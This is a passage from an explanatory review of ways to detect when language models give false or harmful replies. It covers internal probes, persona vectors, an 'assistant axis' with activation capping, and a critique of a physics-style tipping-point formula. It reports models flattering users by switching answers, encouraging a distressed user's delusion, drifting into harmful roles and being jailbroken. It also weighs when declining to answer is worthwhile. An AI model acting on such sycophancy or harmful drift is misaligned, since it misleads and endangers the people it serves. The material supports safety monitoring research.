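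The same gap appears in real models. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, gave three open models correct and false answers from existing collections. The difference of averages had a mean AUROC of 0.834, and logistic regression with a penalty on large weights reached 0.952. None of twelve more elaborate designs did better. When the researchers removed the direction between the averages from the states, detection fell to chance. This was close to inevitable, because removing that direction makes the two averages identical and leaves a linear probe nothing to use, though the researchers treat the result as evidence that the direction is essential. In the example above, only the second number would remain, and it takes the values 1 and 5 in both groups.

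### Before the reply begins

A probe can also use the state at the last token of the user's message, before the model writes anything. Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, tested whether this state predicts the model's behaviour over the whole reply. They mainly used layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. Many of the behaviours they chose, such as declining to answer, are visible in the text, so nobody had to label the training examples by hand. Fewer than 1,000 examples were often enough to train the probe.

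They wanted the probe to make a prediction only when it was likely to be right, and they took the idea from conformal calibration. This method uses prompts that played no part in training the probe and for which the outcome is known. Suppose there are nine such prompts, and the model either declined or answered each one. The probe gave the actual outcomes probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.25. It was wrong about the last prompt, since it gave the other outcome 0.75. The calibration then works as follows:

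1. Choose an acceptable error rate α, for example 20%.
2. With n prompts, compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here it is 10 × 0.8 = 8.
3. Take the k-th highest probability as the threshold. The eighth highest is 0.60.
4. For a new prompt, keep every outcome to which the probe gives at least 0.60. If it gives "decline" 0.85, the system predicts that the model will decline. If it gives the two outcomes 0.55 and 0.45, neither is high enough, and the system makes no prediction.

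The method guarantees that the system will keep the actual outcome of a new prompt at least 80% of the time. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the other nine, the probability of its actual outcome is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to tenth among the ten, and it reaches the threshold in eight of those places. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the prompts were equally likely to arrive in any order. This assumption fails if users start asking different kinds of questions after the calibration.

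Ashok and May describe their predictions as provably reliable, but they set their threshold by a different rule. They use the lowest confidence threshold at which the probe was right on at least 90% of the calibration prompts at or above it. In the example, this threshold is 0.80, where the probe was right on all six prompts. Lowering it to 0.75 would include the error and reduce accuracy to six out of seven, or 86%. The guarantee doesn't cover this rule, and accuracy on new prompts can fall below the 90% target.

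| What the probe predicted | Share of prompts with a prediction | Share of predictions that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model would refuse a possibly malicious request | 83% | over 90% |
| Whether it would decline a possibly unanswerable question (two datasets) | 44% and 15% | over 90% |
| Whether it would follow a strict data format (three datasets) | over 8% on two, none on the third | at least 84% |

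These accuracies are hard to judge without the base rate, because always predicting the more common outcome can also be right most of the time. A more practical result is that a warning system built on the probes reduced successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by 91%, according to the abstract of the conference version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*.

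The probes were much worse at predicting false answers. Ashok and May found that, on multiple-choice questions, the probes did barely better than chance at predicting whether the model would be wrong. They argue that a probe can't detect an error if the model lacks the knowledge to recognise it. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* did find that correctness could be predicted better than chance before the reply, so the limit depends on the model and the questions. Ashok and May's predictions also became less accurate as replies got longer.

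### Invented names and dates

A long reply can mix real and invented details, so a single score for the whole reply isn't very useful. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score each token as the model writes it, to detect invented entities such as people, dates and references. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002".

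To get training examples, the researchers had models write long, detailed replies about topics such as court cases and famous people. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported or not. These labels contain many errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. When the researchers planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the procedure found 80.6% of the false details and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

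The table compares the probes with outward signals on two Llama models from 2024. Token entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. The probe in the last row is trained together with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to the model's layers.

| AUROC | Long replies, 8B | Long replies, 70B | Trivia, 8B | Trivia, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
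| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Perplexity and token entropy are the fairest comparison for the linear probe, because all three take almost no extra computation while the model writes. The probe is far better on long replies. On trivia, token entropy does better than the probe for the smaller model, and it needs no training data, whereas the probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled replies. Semantic entropy takes much more computation and did worse than the probe in all four columns. Adapters give the best results, but they also change the model's replies unless the training penalises such changes. No known study has repeated this comparison on 2026 models.

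Even these probes would raise many false alarms. At a threshold that flags 10% of real entities, the linear probe caught 65% of the invented ones in long replies by the 70B model. If 5% of entities are invented, then out of 1,000 entities the probe would catch about 32 of the 50 invented ones and wrongly flag 95 of the 950 real ones, so about three out of four warnings would be false.

Some false statements contain no invented entity. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" combines a real person with a real city, but she was born in Warsaw. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that the method isn't designed for such errors. Still, the linear probe for the 70B model detected wrong solutions to mathematics problems with an AUROC of 0.86, though it wasn't trained on such problems, so it must respond to something more general than made-up names.

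### Directions for character traits

When a model encourages a user's delusion, its manner changes as well as its claims, and researchers have looked for this change in the model's internal states. *Persona Vectors* (2025), by R. Chen, Arditi and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, introduced a method for finding directions in these states that correspond to traits such as malice or sycophancy.

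Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the steps. The researchers write instructions that bring out a trait and instructions that suppress it, and the model answers the same questions under both. Another model rates the answers, and the researchers keep only those that clearly show the intended behaviour. They average the internal states over the tokens of the answers in each group and subtract:

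persona vector = average state with the trait − average state with its opposite

A vector for a trait can be computed in the same way as the one for truth, as a difference of averages. A program can then monitor the trait by projecting each new reply onto the vector to get a score. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), these scores rose steadily with the strength of the trait requested in the system prompt.

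Researchers can also steer the model by adding the vector to its states while it writes. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that steering made OLMo-3, an open model, more malicious or more sycophantic, so the vector affects the model's behaviour as well as correlating with it. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, but a warning system also needs evidence that a high score comes before a bad reply.

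### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested this for a broader change, in which a model stops behaving like an assistant. They had three open models answer 240 questions as 275 characters, from a reviewer to a ghost, and then as themselves. The assistant axis is a model's average internal state when answering as itself minus its average state across the roles it fully adopted. A high projection onto this axis means the model is close to its usual character.

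They then had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their usual character when they helped with code or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about whether AI is conscious. Emotional confessions, requests to write in a particular voice and demands that the model describe its own experience caused the most drift. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models in character.

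A reply's position on the axis depended more on the user's latest message than on gradual drift. The content of that message accounted for 53 to 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. In one conversation, Qwen 3 32B began by playing an insider trader and returned to its normal range after a series of practical questions.

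Coding may be less protective than these results suggest. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models unrelated questions, such as what their favourite programming language was, at different points in a real coding session with more than 1,200 user turns. Compared with meaningless text of the same length, the session made 17 of the models answer noticeably less like a standard assistant. For example, they named a favourite language, which is harmless, instead of explaining that they have none. A short reminder usually restored their manner. These findings are compatible with those of Lu and colleagues, who measured the models' internal states while they answered coding questions, whereas Ding and colleagues measured the wording of answers to personal questions.

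Lu and colleagues tested whether drift leads to harm by preparing 2,750 opening exchanges in which the model played various roles, then following each with 440 harmful questions, such as how to run a ransomware attack. The further the first reply was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often the model answered harmfully. The correlation was between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounts for about 15 to 27% of the variation. Harmful replies were very rare near the assistant end. But a model playing an angel is about as far from that end as one playing a demon, and it gives fewer harmful answers. A low projection is therefore only weak evidence that a reply is bad, though still a reason to check it.

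### Limiting the drift

If leaving the usual character makes harm more likely, keeping the model in character should reduce it. Lu and colleagues tried this with activation capping, which changes a state only when its projection falls below a minimum τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, scaled to length 1, and h · v is the projection. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to the state and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is 0 and the state doesn't change. The researchers applied the formula in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers.

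Capping reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that told the model to play a harmful role, without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Such prompts had succeeded 65 to 89% of the time without capping, so roughly a quarter to a third would still succeed after a 60% reduction. The effect may be smaller on new prompts, because the researchers compared many settings and reported the best.

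They also replayed a few conversations in which a model had failed badly. In one, Llama had encouraged a simulated user who wanted to leave the world behind. With capping, it recognised signs of serious distress and suggested contact with other people. These cases resemble the Stanford chat logs more than the ransomware questions do, but there are only a few of them. None of the models was a reasoning model or among the strongest of its time.

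### Truth or something that resembles it

A high AUROC doesn't show what a probe detects. If most of the false answers in its training data are about medicine and most of the true ones about geography, the probe may learn to recognise medicine. It may also learn less obvious clues, such as the wording of the false answers. *PARALLAX* (2026) warns that such surface clues are pervasive in popular collections of hallucinations. Lee and colleagues tested the simplest clue, answer length, and found that it alone had an AUROC of at most 0.61, far below their probe's. They couldn't rule out that the probe was detecting differences in style.

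A perfect score can be a reason to doubt a probe. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on honest answers and lies about geography also separated the two perfectly in science and history, with an AUROC of 1. *Rift* used only 12 facts per subject and acknowledges that the probe may have picked up the surface structure of the lies.

One good test of a truth probe is to add the word "not", which reverses a statement's truth but changes little of its wording. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes on early layers separated simple true and false statements almost perfectly. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0, meaning they labelled nearly every true statement false and nearly every false statement true. The probes may have learned which words go together, such as "Paris" and "France", regardless of whether the statement contains "not". Probes on the middle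 layers didn't have this problem.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) states the general rule that if the true answer and the answer the instructions call for always match in training, more data of the same kind can't show which one the probe detects. Researchers need test cases in which the two differ.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statements: definitions, facts about the world, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and moral judgements. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. But the probes almost completely failed on sycophancy (AUROC of about 0.55), where the model had answered a science question and then switched its answer after a user who claimed expertise preferred a different one.

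That failure matters because giving in to users is one of the main ways conversations go wrong. However, the truth probe may have had no lie to detect. Ying and colleagues count the switch as a lie, but a claim of expertise is also evidence, so the model may have processed the user's answer as the more likely one.

In a further test, the researchers told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected false statements. A probe trained on these examples had an AUROC of 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, well below chance. It had apparently learned to detect whether a statement fitted the user's expectations. A single probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophancy, performed well on all of them. A general direction for truth therefore seems to exist, but a probe trained on a narrow set of examples doesn't reliably find it.

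Like semantic entropy, probes can also miss falsehoods that a model states confidently. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) studied falsehoods that models learn from misleading correlations in their training data. For example, if most people with a certain surname in the data came from one country, a model might wrongly say that someone else with that surname comes from there. Models state such falsehoods with high confidence, and both confidence measures and internal probes had trouble detecting them.

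### New subjects, languages and models

Evidence is mixed on whether probes work on subjects they weren't trained on. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that probes transferred between sets of general factual questions but usually not to specialised fields such as biology. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found the opposite on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where probes trained on simple factual statements did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Simple statements may be cleaner training examples, even for a test about something else.

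Ying and colleagues show that the angle between two probes' directions can be a misleading guide to whether the probes will transfer. The model's internal states vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along most others, so two probes can differ along thousands of directions that barely affect the score. A measure that weights each direction by how much the states vary along it explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary angle. Some researchers rely on the ordinary angle. Lee and colleagues, for example, found that the directions from their three datasets were almost at right angles, and concluded that a probe needs new examples for each type of hallucination.

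A probe can also fail on the same questions if the answers come from a different source. Lee and colleagues found a difference-of-averages direction using prepared answers, then applied it to answers that the chat version of Qwen2.5 7B had written itself. Its AUROC was 0.477, no better than guessing. The same method had reached 0.815 with the base version of the model on prepared answers to questions from the same collection. Lee and colleagues' high scores on prepared answers are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work in live conversations. Obeso and colleagues trained on models' own replies, so their results are more relevant to a working chatbot.

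Updating a model can also make its probes less accurate. When Ying and colleagues trained probes on ordinary true and false statements, the probes detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in the 70B base model, but only 0.62 after the training that turned it into a chat model. Persona vectors seem to last longer. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that vectors from the first 1% of OLMo-3's pretraining could still steer the finished chat model. But they tested steering, and a vector can keep steering a model while becoming less accurate as a warning of bad replies.

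A probe trained on one model can't be used on an unrelated model, because the numbers in the two models' states have different meanings. According to *Grounding Probes* (2026), each probe works with only one model, one layer and one numerical precision. A developer can instead run the probe's original model on replies written by another model. When Obeso and colleagues did this with five open models, AUROC was usually only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own replies. People who use a closed chatbot could check its replies this way without access to its internal numbers, but they would have to run a second model.

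The warning signs are harder to assess across languages and in later turns. The experiments by Lee, Obeso, Ying and their colleagues don't compare languages, or early turns with late ones. Lu and colleagues found the assistant axis from single replies, then tracked the model's position on it over 15 turns, and it fell in the conversations that ended badly. This is promising for long conversations, but it comes from a few cases with simulated users. A developer would have to collect labelled replies from late turns, and in each language, to know whether a probe still works on them.

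## Can a formula say when a conversation will turn harmful?

Two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and his doctoral student Frank Yingjie Huo, have proposed a formula for how much acceptable text a language model will produce before its output turns harmful. A working formula would be an advance over probes, which only score the model's current state. The formula is correct for a highly simplified network with one attention head. The evidence that it works on chat models is weak, mainly because the most direct test used seven models without safety training, all released between 2019 and 2023.

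Johnson and Huo introduced the formula in April 2025 in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*. In *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (2026), they treated the network as a single "effective" attention head. The journal Patterns published another version on 8 October 2026, according to Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

The physicists are especially worried about models that run on a phone or laptop without an internet connection. In Homeland Security Newswire's *Simple Math Formula Predicts When AI Chatbots Will Go Rogue*, Johnson cites doctors who can't send patient data to the cloud and soldiers who have no signal. No online filter can catch a dangerous reply in these cases, so a warning would have to come from the device.

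### Good and bad text compete for attention

The theory divides text into three kinds: neutral text such as the user's question (A), desirable text (B), and undesirable text (D). (In the first paper, B stood for bad text and G for good.) Each kind has a vector, which is a list of numbers. The theory compares vectors with the dot product, which multiplies matching numbers and adds the results. For A = (0.4, −0.3) and B = (0.8, 0), the dot product is 0.4 × 0.8 + (−0.3) × 0 = 0.32. Dot products are large when two vectors are long and point in similar directions.

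The simplified head writes each new piece of text in three steps:

1. It computes the dot product of the latest piece with every piece so far, including itself. Softmax turns these numbers into attention weights that add up to 1.
2. It averages the vectors of all the pieces, using these weights. The result is the context vector C, which Johnson compares to a compass needle.
3. It writes the kind of text whose vector has the largest dot product with C.

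Suppose the prompt is A and the head has already written n pieces of B. The latest piece is B, so the weight on A is proportional to e^(A·B), and the weight on each B is proportional to e^(B·B). If Z is the sum of these terms, the context vector is

C = (e^(A·B) · A + n · e^(B·B) · B) / Z

The head switches to D when C·D is larger than C·B, or in other words when C·(D − B) is above zero. Z is always positive, so it doesn't affect the sign, and the condition becomes

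e^(A·B) · [A·(D − B)] + n · e^(B·B) · [B·(D − B)] > 0

Solving for n gives the tipping point:

n* = [A·(B − D)] / [B·(D − B)] · e^(B·(A − B))

Rounded up, n* is the number of good pieces the head writes before the first bad one. There are three possible outcomes:

| Which kind the prompt favours | Which kind good text favours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| D (A·D > A·B) | Either | Bad text immediately |
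| B (A·B > A·D) | D (B·D > B·B) | Good text, then bad |
| B (A·B > A·D) | B (B·B > B·D) | Good text indefinitely |

In the second case, the prompt holds the head back from D, but every new piece of B reduces the prompt's share of attention.

### A worked example

Take the same A and B, with D = (0.9, 0.5), and an effective temperature of 1, which means that softmax uses the dot products unchanged. Then A·B is 0.32 and A·D is 0.21, so the prompt favours good text by 0.11. But B·B is 0.64 and B·D is 0.72, so good text favours bad text by 0.08. The formula gives

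n* = (0.11 / 0.08) · e^(0.32 − 0.64) = 1.375 × 0.726 ≈ 0.998

This rounds up to 1, so the head produces one good piece and then switches to bad text. The switch happens when the prompt's share of attention falls below 0.08 / (0.11 + 0.08), or 42.11%. After one good piece, the share is 42.07%, just below that threshold, so the next output is D.

The timing is very sensitive to the vectors. Changing the first number in D from 0.9 to 0.82 raises the number of good pieces from 1 to 7. At 0.79, the head never switches. Forecasting an exact step this way would require very accurate measurements of a model's vectors.

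A longer prompt adds one term for each of its pieces P:

n* = Σ_P e^(P·B) · [P·(B − D)] / (e^(B·B) · [B·(D − B)])

The table shows what happens when the prompt is A, C, C, A, where C is a fourth kind of text:

| Prompt | Vector for C | Top of the fraction | n* | Rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.151 | 0.998 | 1 |
| A, C, C, A | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.021 | 0.14 | 1 |
| A, C, C, A | (−0.2, −0.2) | 0.507 | 3.34 | 4 |

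In the second row, C favours D, and the two Cs together nearly cancel the effect of both As. In the third, C favours B and delays the switch. (The 4 depends on the assumption that the head can write only B or D. If it could also write A, it would start by repeating A.) *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) gives a similar example that tips twice, first from A to B and then from B to D.

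In the first paper, Johnson and Huo use the formula to answer whether people should be polite to chatbots. They argue that words such as "please" are unrelated to both good and bad answers, so the words' dot products with B and D are close to zero and they hardly affect n*. But this is an assumption, which Johnson and Huo don't test on a real model. If polite words behaved like C in the table, they could change n* considerably.

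Johnson told Live Science that changing the order of questions can make a model's output turn harmful. GPT-2's replies were acceptable when the physicists asked "Are vaccines bad?" before other contested questions, but concerning when they asked it last. The one-head formula adds up the pieces of a prompt, so their order should matter little. Vectors measured inside GPT-2 can reflect the order of the questions, but the formula itself can't explain the effect, except through the choice of the first piece of output.

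### Does attention simply spread too thin?

The prompt's share of attention falls as the reply grows, from 100% to 42% to 27% in the example, but this causes a switch only if good text favours bad text more than it favours more good text. Johnson and Huo originally explained tipping without this condition, as attention that spreads too thin and suddenly "snaps". George Washington University's *The Hidden Tipping Point Inside AI Medical Advice* (2026) still described the cause as overstretched attention.

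The condition B·D > B·B can hold only if D is a longer vector than B. In the example, D has length 1.03 and B has length 0.8. If all the vectors had the same length, the simplified head could produce bad text immediately or never, but it couldn't switch from good to bad later.

In *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, Huo and Johnson (2026) extend the theory to any number of layers. The switch still happens when the prompt's share falls below the same threshold, but it happens later because each layer mixes some of the prompt back in. To simplify the mathematics, they assume one head per layer and leave out the matrices that a real head learns in training.

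They also removed every part of GPT-2 except attention, and the model still fell into repetition, as the full model did. This is good evidence that attention alone can cause repetition, but a model that repeats itself isn't necessarily harmful.

### Nineteen out of twenty-one

To apply the formula to a real model, the physicists first write six desirable phrases and six undesirable ones. For the question "Is the Earth flat?", one desirable phrase is "The Earth is round" and one undesirable phrase is "The Earth is flat". They run the phrases through the model and average its internal states at the next-to-last layer for each set to get the vectors B and D. C is the average state over the prompt and the first token of the model's reply.

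*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* reports a test of a formula on seven models: two versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models and two OPT models. The three questions were whether the Earth is flat, whether vaccines are dangerous and whether it is fun to hurt people. The formula correctly predicted whether the switch would be immediate or delayed in 19 of the 21 cases. Nautilus wrote that the formula had predicted whether a model would flip immediately, later or never, but the test had only two classes. The 18 out of 19 reported in the publicity for the Patterns article leaves out two cases near the boundary, one of which the formula got wrong.

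The physicists compare their 19 correct predictions out of 21 with tossing a coin, which would do at least that well about once in 9,000 tries. But immediate switches were much more common than delayed ones, so always guessing "immediate" would do better than a coin. In February 2026, when the physicists reported 16 correct predictions out of 18 on the six smaller models, that guess would have been right 13 times. The later test added three cases from Pythia-12B, so if the first 18 outcomes stayed the same, the guess would be right in 13 to 16 of the 21 cases, or 62 to 76%. A method that is right 76% of the time has about a 9% chance of getting at least 19 right, and the chance falls to 0.4% at 62%.

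Even these calculations treat the 21 cases as independent, although they come from three questions asked of related models. Huo and Johnson acknowledge both this dependence and the imbalance between the classes.

A more serious problem is that the prediction and the outcome are nearly the same measurement, so some of the agreement between them is built into the test. The formula predicts an immediate switch if C·(D − B) is positive after the first generated token. The physicists then record the switch as happening when the model's internal state first favours D, rather than when a reader would judge that the reply had changed.

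As a separate check, Johnson and Huo classified the generated sentences by meaning. For the six smaller models, their classifications matched the internal states in 16 of 18 cases on whether the reply began with undesirable text. Both mismatches were false alarms involving negation. "The Earth is not flat" shares most of its words with "The Earth is flat", so the two have similar average states. This could be a serious weakness in a chat model, because good replies often repeat a false claim to deny it. According to Nautilus, the formula also works less well when there are more than two competing answers.

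Seeing the first generated token also makes prediction easier. If a model starts its answer to "Is the Earth flat?" with "Yes", much of the outcome is already clear. A warning at this point could still stop the rest of the reply, but it is less impressive than a forecast from the question alone.

The test also scored only the class, not the number of good pieces before a delayed switch, although that number distinguishes the formula from an ordinary warning signal. It didn't follow a conversation in which a user responds, either. Johnson told FirstPrinciples that the prompt and the model's training determine the tipping point from the start. This is true of a single reply without randomness, but in a conversation each new user message changes C. The physicists therefore recompute the forecast at every turn, and it can't account for what the user will write next.

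### Watching the change through the layers

Johnson and Huo also tracked C·(D − B) through the 36 layers of Pythia-12B as the model processed "Is the Earth flat?" The value was slightly negative in the first few layers, which favours the desirable answer. It then became positive and grew to 405 times its early size by the last layer they examined. It grew 327- to 405-fold across the three contested questions, but only 25-fold for a control question, "What is the capital of France?"

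They conclude that the model builds its preference for the undesirable answer as it processes the text, rather than taking it directly from the input words. The difference from the control question supports this, but they used only one control. The factor of 405 is less impressive than it looks because the early value was close to zero. Dot products also grow as vectors get longer, and residual stream vectors often get longer as each layer adds to them.

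The "fusion-fission" in the paper's title refers to how the tokens' vectors group and separate from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, they formed a tight cluster after one layer, broke up, joined again in layers 17 to 28, then separated into desirable and undesirable groups. The physicists compare this to the way animal groups merge and split. But the formula for n* doesn't use the clusters, so observing them doesn't test the formula's forecasts.

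### Testing the theory on the Stanford chat logs

The largest test uses the chat logs of the 19 people who reported harm to researchers at Stanford. From 207,443 chatbot replies, Johnson and Huo estimated what makes an undesirable reply more likely. They report odds ratios, which are the factors by which each predictor multiplies the odds:

| Predictor | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
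| Share of earlier content that was undesirable | 4.73 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| Undesirable user message immediately before | 2.70 | 1.75 to 4.18 |
| Length of the conversation so far | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.17 |

For example, if an undesirable reply has a probability of 20%, its odds are 0.25. An odds ratio of 2.70 raises them to about 0.68, which is a probability of 40%.

*Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* presents the order of these three numbers as something only the theory predicts. But an odds ratio depends on the unit of measurement. If 4.73 describes a change from 0% to 100% undesirable content, then a rise of 10 percentage points multiplies the odds by only 1.17, less than the effect of a single user message.

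A much simpler explanation would also account for this pattern. Suppose half of all conversations contain 10% undesirable messages, the other half contain 80%, and no message influences any other. The share of undesirable content so far would soon show which kind of conversation it is, the latest user message would be a weaker clue, and length would be no clue at all. Because many messages are a better guide to the topic than one, the first two odds ratios could differ even if conversations merely stayed on the same topic. The physicists argue that in that case the two would be about equal.

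They also found that undesirable replies tend to follow one another more than they would if the replies were shuffled. The correlation between consecutive replies was 0.09, compared with −0.07 after shuffling. The difference is very unlikely to be chance in such a large sample, but the correlation is weak, and conversations that stay on one topic could also produce it.

None of this tests the vectors directly, as Johnson and Huo acknowledge. GPT-4o wrote most of the replies, and its internal states are not public, so the regression uses the Stanford team's labels for both the predictors and the outcome. The results are compatible with the theory, but they would look the same if the model had no vectors of the kind it describes.

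### Did the first paper predict this?

Johnson and Huo say the results from the chat logs confirm three predictions they published in April 2025, eleven months before the Stanford study. They predicted that a larger share of earlier undesirable content brings the tipping point closer and matters more than length, that an undesirable user message is a strong trigger, and that undesirable replies tend to continue once they have begun.

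The main text of the April 2025 paper states only the last one. In its simplified network, the output stays bad forever after the switch. The formula implies that bad text in the prompt should bring the switch closer, but the main text doesn't state this or discuss a user's later messages. The paper's account of attention spreading thinner as the text grows suggests, if anything, that longer conversations should be more dangerous, not that length has no effect.

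The evidence on length is mixed in any case, because longer histories did make delusional replies more common in *DelusionEval*.

### A car and its spark plug

Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield who wasn't involved in the research, told Live Science that the physicists "reduce a huge system to a single tiny component". He compared this to explaining a car by studying one spark plug. He also objected that their simplified model can't represent safety training and that they tested the formula only on old, basic models. He said the results don't provide significant evidence for their conclusions.

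Johnson replied that the open models have the same basic design as the most advanced systems, and that some of the models he and Huo used have billions of parameters. The first point is reasonable, since all these models use attention, but a shared design doesn't mean their failures have the same cause. On the second point, only one of the seven models in the main test, Pythia-12B, has billions of parameters. The next largest has 410 million.

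The physicists also have a partial answer to the spark plug comparison. They set most of the weights in a complete transformer layer with ten attention heads close to those of the simplified head, then added random variation. Across 50 versions, the switch came after 5.1 steps on average, compared with 4 for the simplified head. The extra parts therefore don't necessarily prevent tipping, but a trained model may still behave differently from the simplified head, because training can move the weights much further.

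Johnson and Huo point out that models fail both with and without safety training, and infer that the training changes the competition between good and bad text but doesn't remove it. They cite a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, in which ten commercial chatbots talked to users who seemed to be planning violence. The share of harmful replies ranged from 31% for Claude to 100% for Perplexity. A useful forecast would need to account for this difference, which the formula can't do without access to the models' internal numbers.

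According to Nautilus, the physicists didn't test the leading commercial models because they lacked this access. But open chat models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 32B were available, so lack of access doesn't explain why the main test left out every model with safety training. The physicists did use Llama 3.1 70B in another experiment, but only to study how patterns in its output change with temperature. No known study has tested the tipping formula on a chat model from 2026.

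Johnson and Huo are more cautious in *Multispin Physics*, where they write that there will surely never be a mathematical theory that fully explains the output of systems such as ChatGPT. They argue that a theory of tipping can leave out most of the details.

### How different is it from a probe?

The quantity C·(D − B) is almost identical to the score of a difference-of-averages probe that uses the phrases as its good and bad examples. Huo and Johnson emphasise that they set the direction D − B in advance instead of training a classifier. But someone still has to choose and label the twelve phrases, much as they would for a probe.

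The main practical difference is that researchers can adjust a probe's threshold to separate the examples, while the formula's threshold is always zero. In the worked example, B·(D − B) is 0.08 and D·(D − B) is 0.34. Both are above zero, so the formula classifies even the average good text as undesirable. A threshold halfway between them, at 0.21, would classify both correctly.

Zero is the right boundary for the simplified head because it selects whichever kind of text has the larger dot product. A full model instead computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. It doesn't compare the averages of six good and six bad phrases, so its behaviour won't necessarily change when C·(D − B) crosses zero.

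Johnson and Huo checked whether they had merely rediscovered the refusal direction, a known direction in a model's internal states that affects whether it declines a request. They measured the cosine between their direction and the refusal direction, which is 1 if the two are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Pythia-12B, it was 0.04 for the question about France and between 0.38 and 0.65 for the contested questions. The two directions are therefore different, but they overlap considerably for the contested questions, since two random directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions would normally have a cosine close to zero.

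No known study has compared the formula with an ordinary probe on the same conversations. Such a comparison would need chat models, some conversations that end well and some that end badly, and people to judge the replies. It would also need to count false alarms in conversations that stay harmless. The formula could be useful even if it only matched the probe at recognising bad replies, provided its n* gave an earlier or more precise warning.

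### If harm can be explained, is it foreseeable?

Johnson also made a legal and moral argument to Nautilus. When companies say nobody understands how their models work, he said, any harm becomes nobody's fault. Once somebody does understand, he argues, the harm is foreseeable and the companies should have guarded against it. Huo and Johnson likewise call a broad class of AI failures a "foreseeable engineering risk".

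An explanation of why models fail can strengthen a case against a company, especially if it comes with a practical way to prevent the harm. But a general explanation doesn't show that the company could have foreseen what happened in a particular conversation. To show that, the formula would have to give reliable warnings on the company's own model, early enough to act on them.

A company can also foresee harm without understanding its cause, because repeated failures show that more are likely. Once researchers posing as teenagers had received hundreds of harmful replies from ChatGPT, OpenAI had reason to expect that real teenagers would receive them too.

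## What should a system do when it is warned?

A system should act on a warning only when acting is likely to cost less than the failure it might prevent. Suppose a wrong answer costs 20 units, declining to answer costs 1, and a correct answer costs nothing. If an answer has a chance p of being wrong, giving it costs 20p on average. That is less than 1 only if p is below 5%, so the system should answer below that level of risk and decline above it. In general, it should answer when

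p < cost of declining / cost of a wrong answer

Somebody has to choose these costs, and they depend on the use. In a pub quiz, a wrong date costs little more than no date, but a wrong drug dose can kill. The same model should therefore decline far more often in a pharmacy's app than in a quiz app. (Kalai and colleagues' proposal for grading benchmarks relies on the same arithmetic. A penalty of 19 points would give the 5% limit.)

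A system can also do something between answering and declining. Suppose that asking the user a clarifying question costs 0.2 units and prevents half of all errors. The average costs are then:

| Chance of error | Answer | Ask, then answer | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 20% | 4 | 2.2 | 1 |

With these numbers, asking is the best choice when the chance of error is between 2% and 8%. A response with little downside is worth using on weaker evidence than one with a large downside.

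### Answering fewer questions

A system that declines its riskiest questions makes fewer errors but helps fewer people. Researchers describe this trade-off with two numbers: coverage, the share of questions the system answers, and the error rate among those answers. Suppose a model receives 1,000 questions. It has a 2% chance of error on 500 of them, 10% on another 300, and 40% on the last 200. With the costs above, the choices are:

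| What the system answers | Coverage | Error rate among answers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 100% | 12% | 2,400 |
| The 2% and 10% groups | 80% | 5% | 1,000 |
| The 2% group | 50% | 2% | 700 |
| Nothing | 0% | – | 1,000 |

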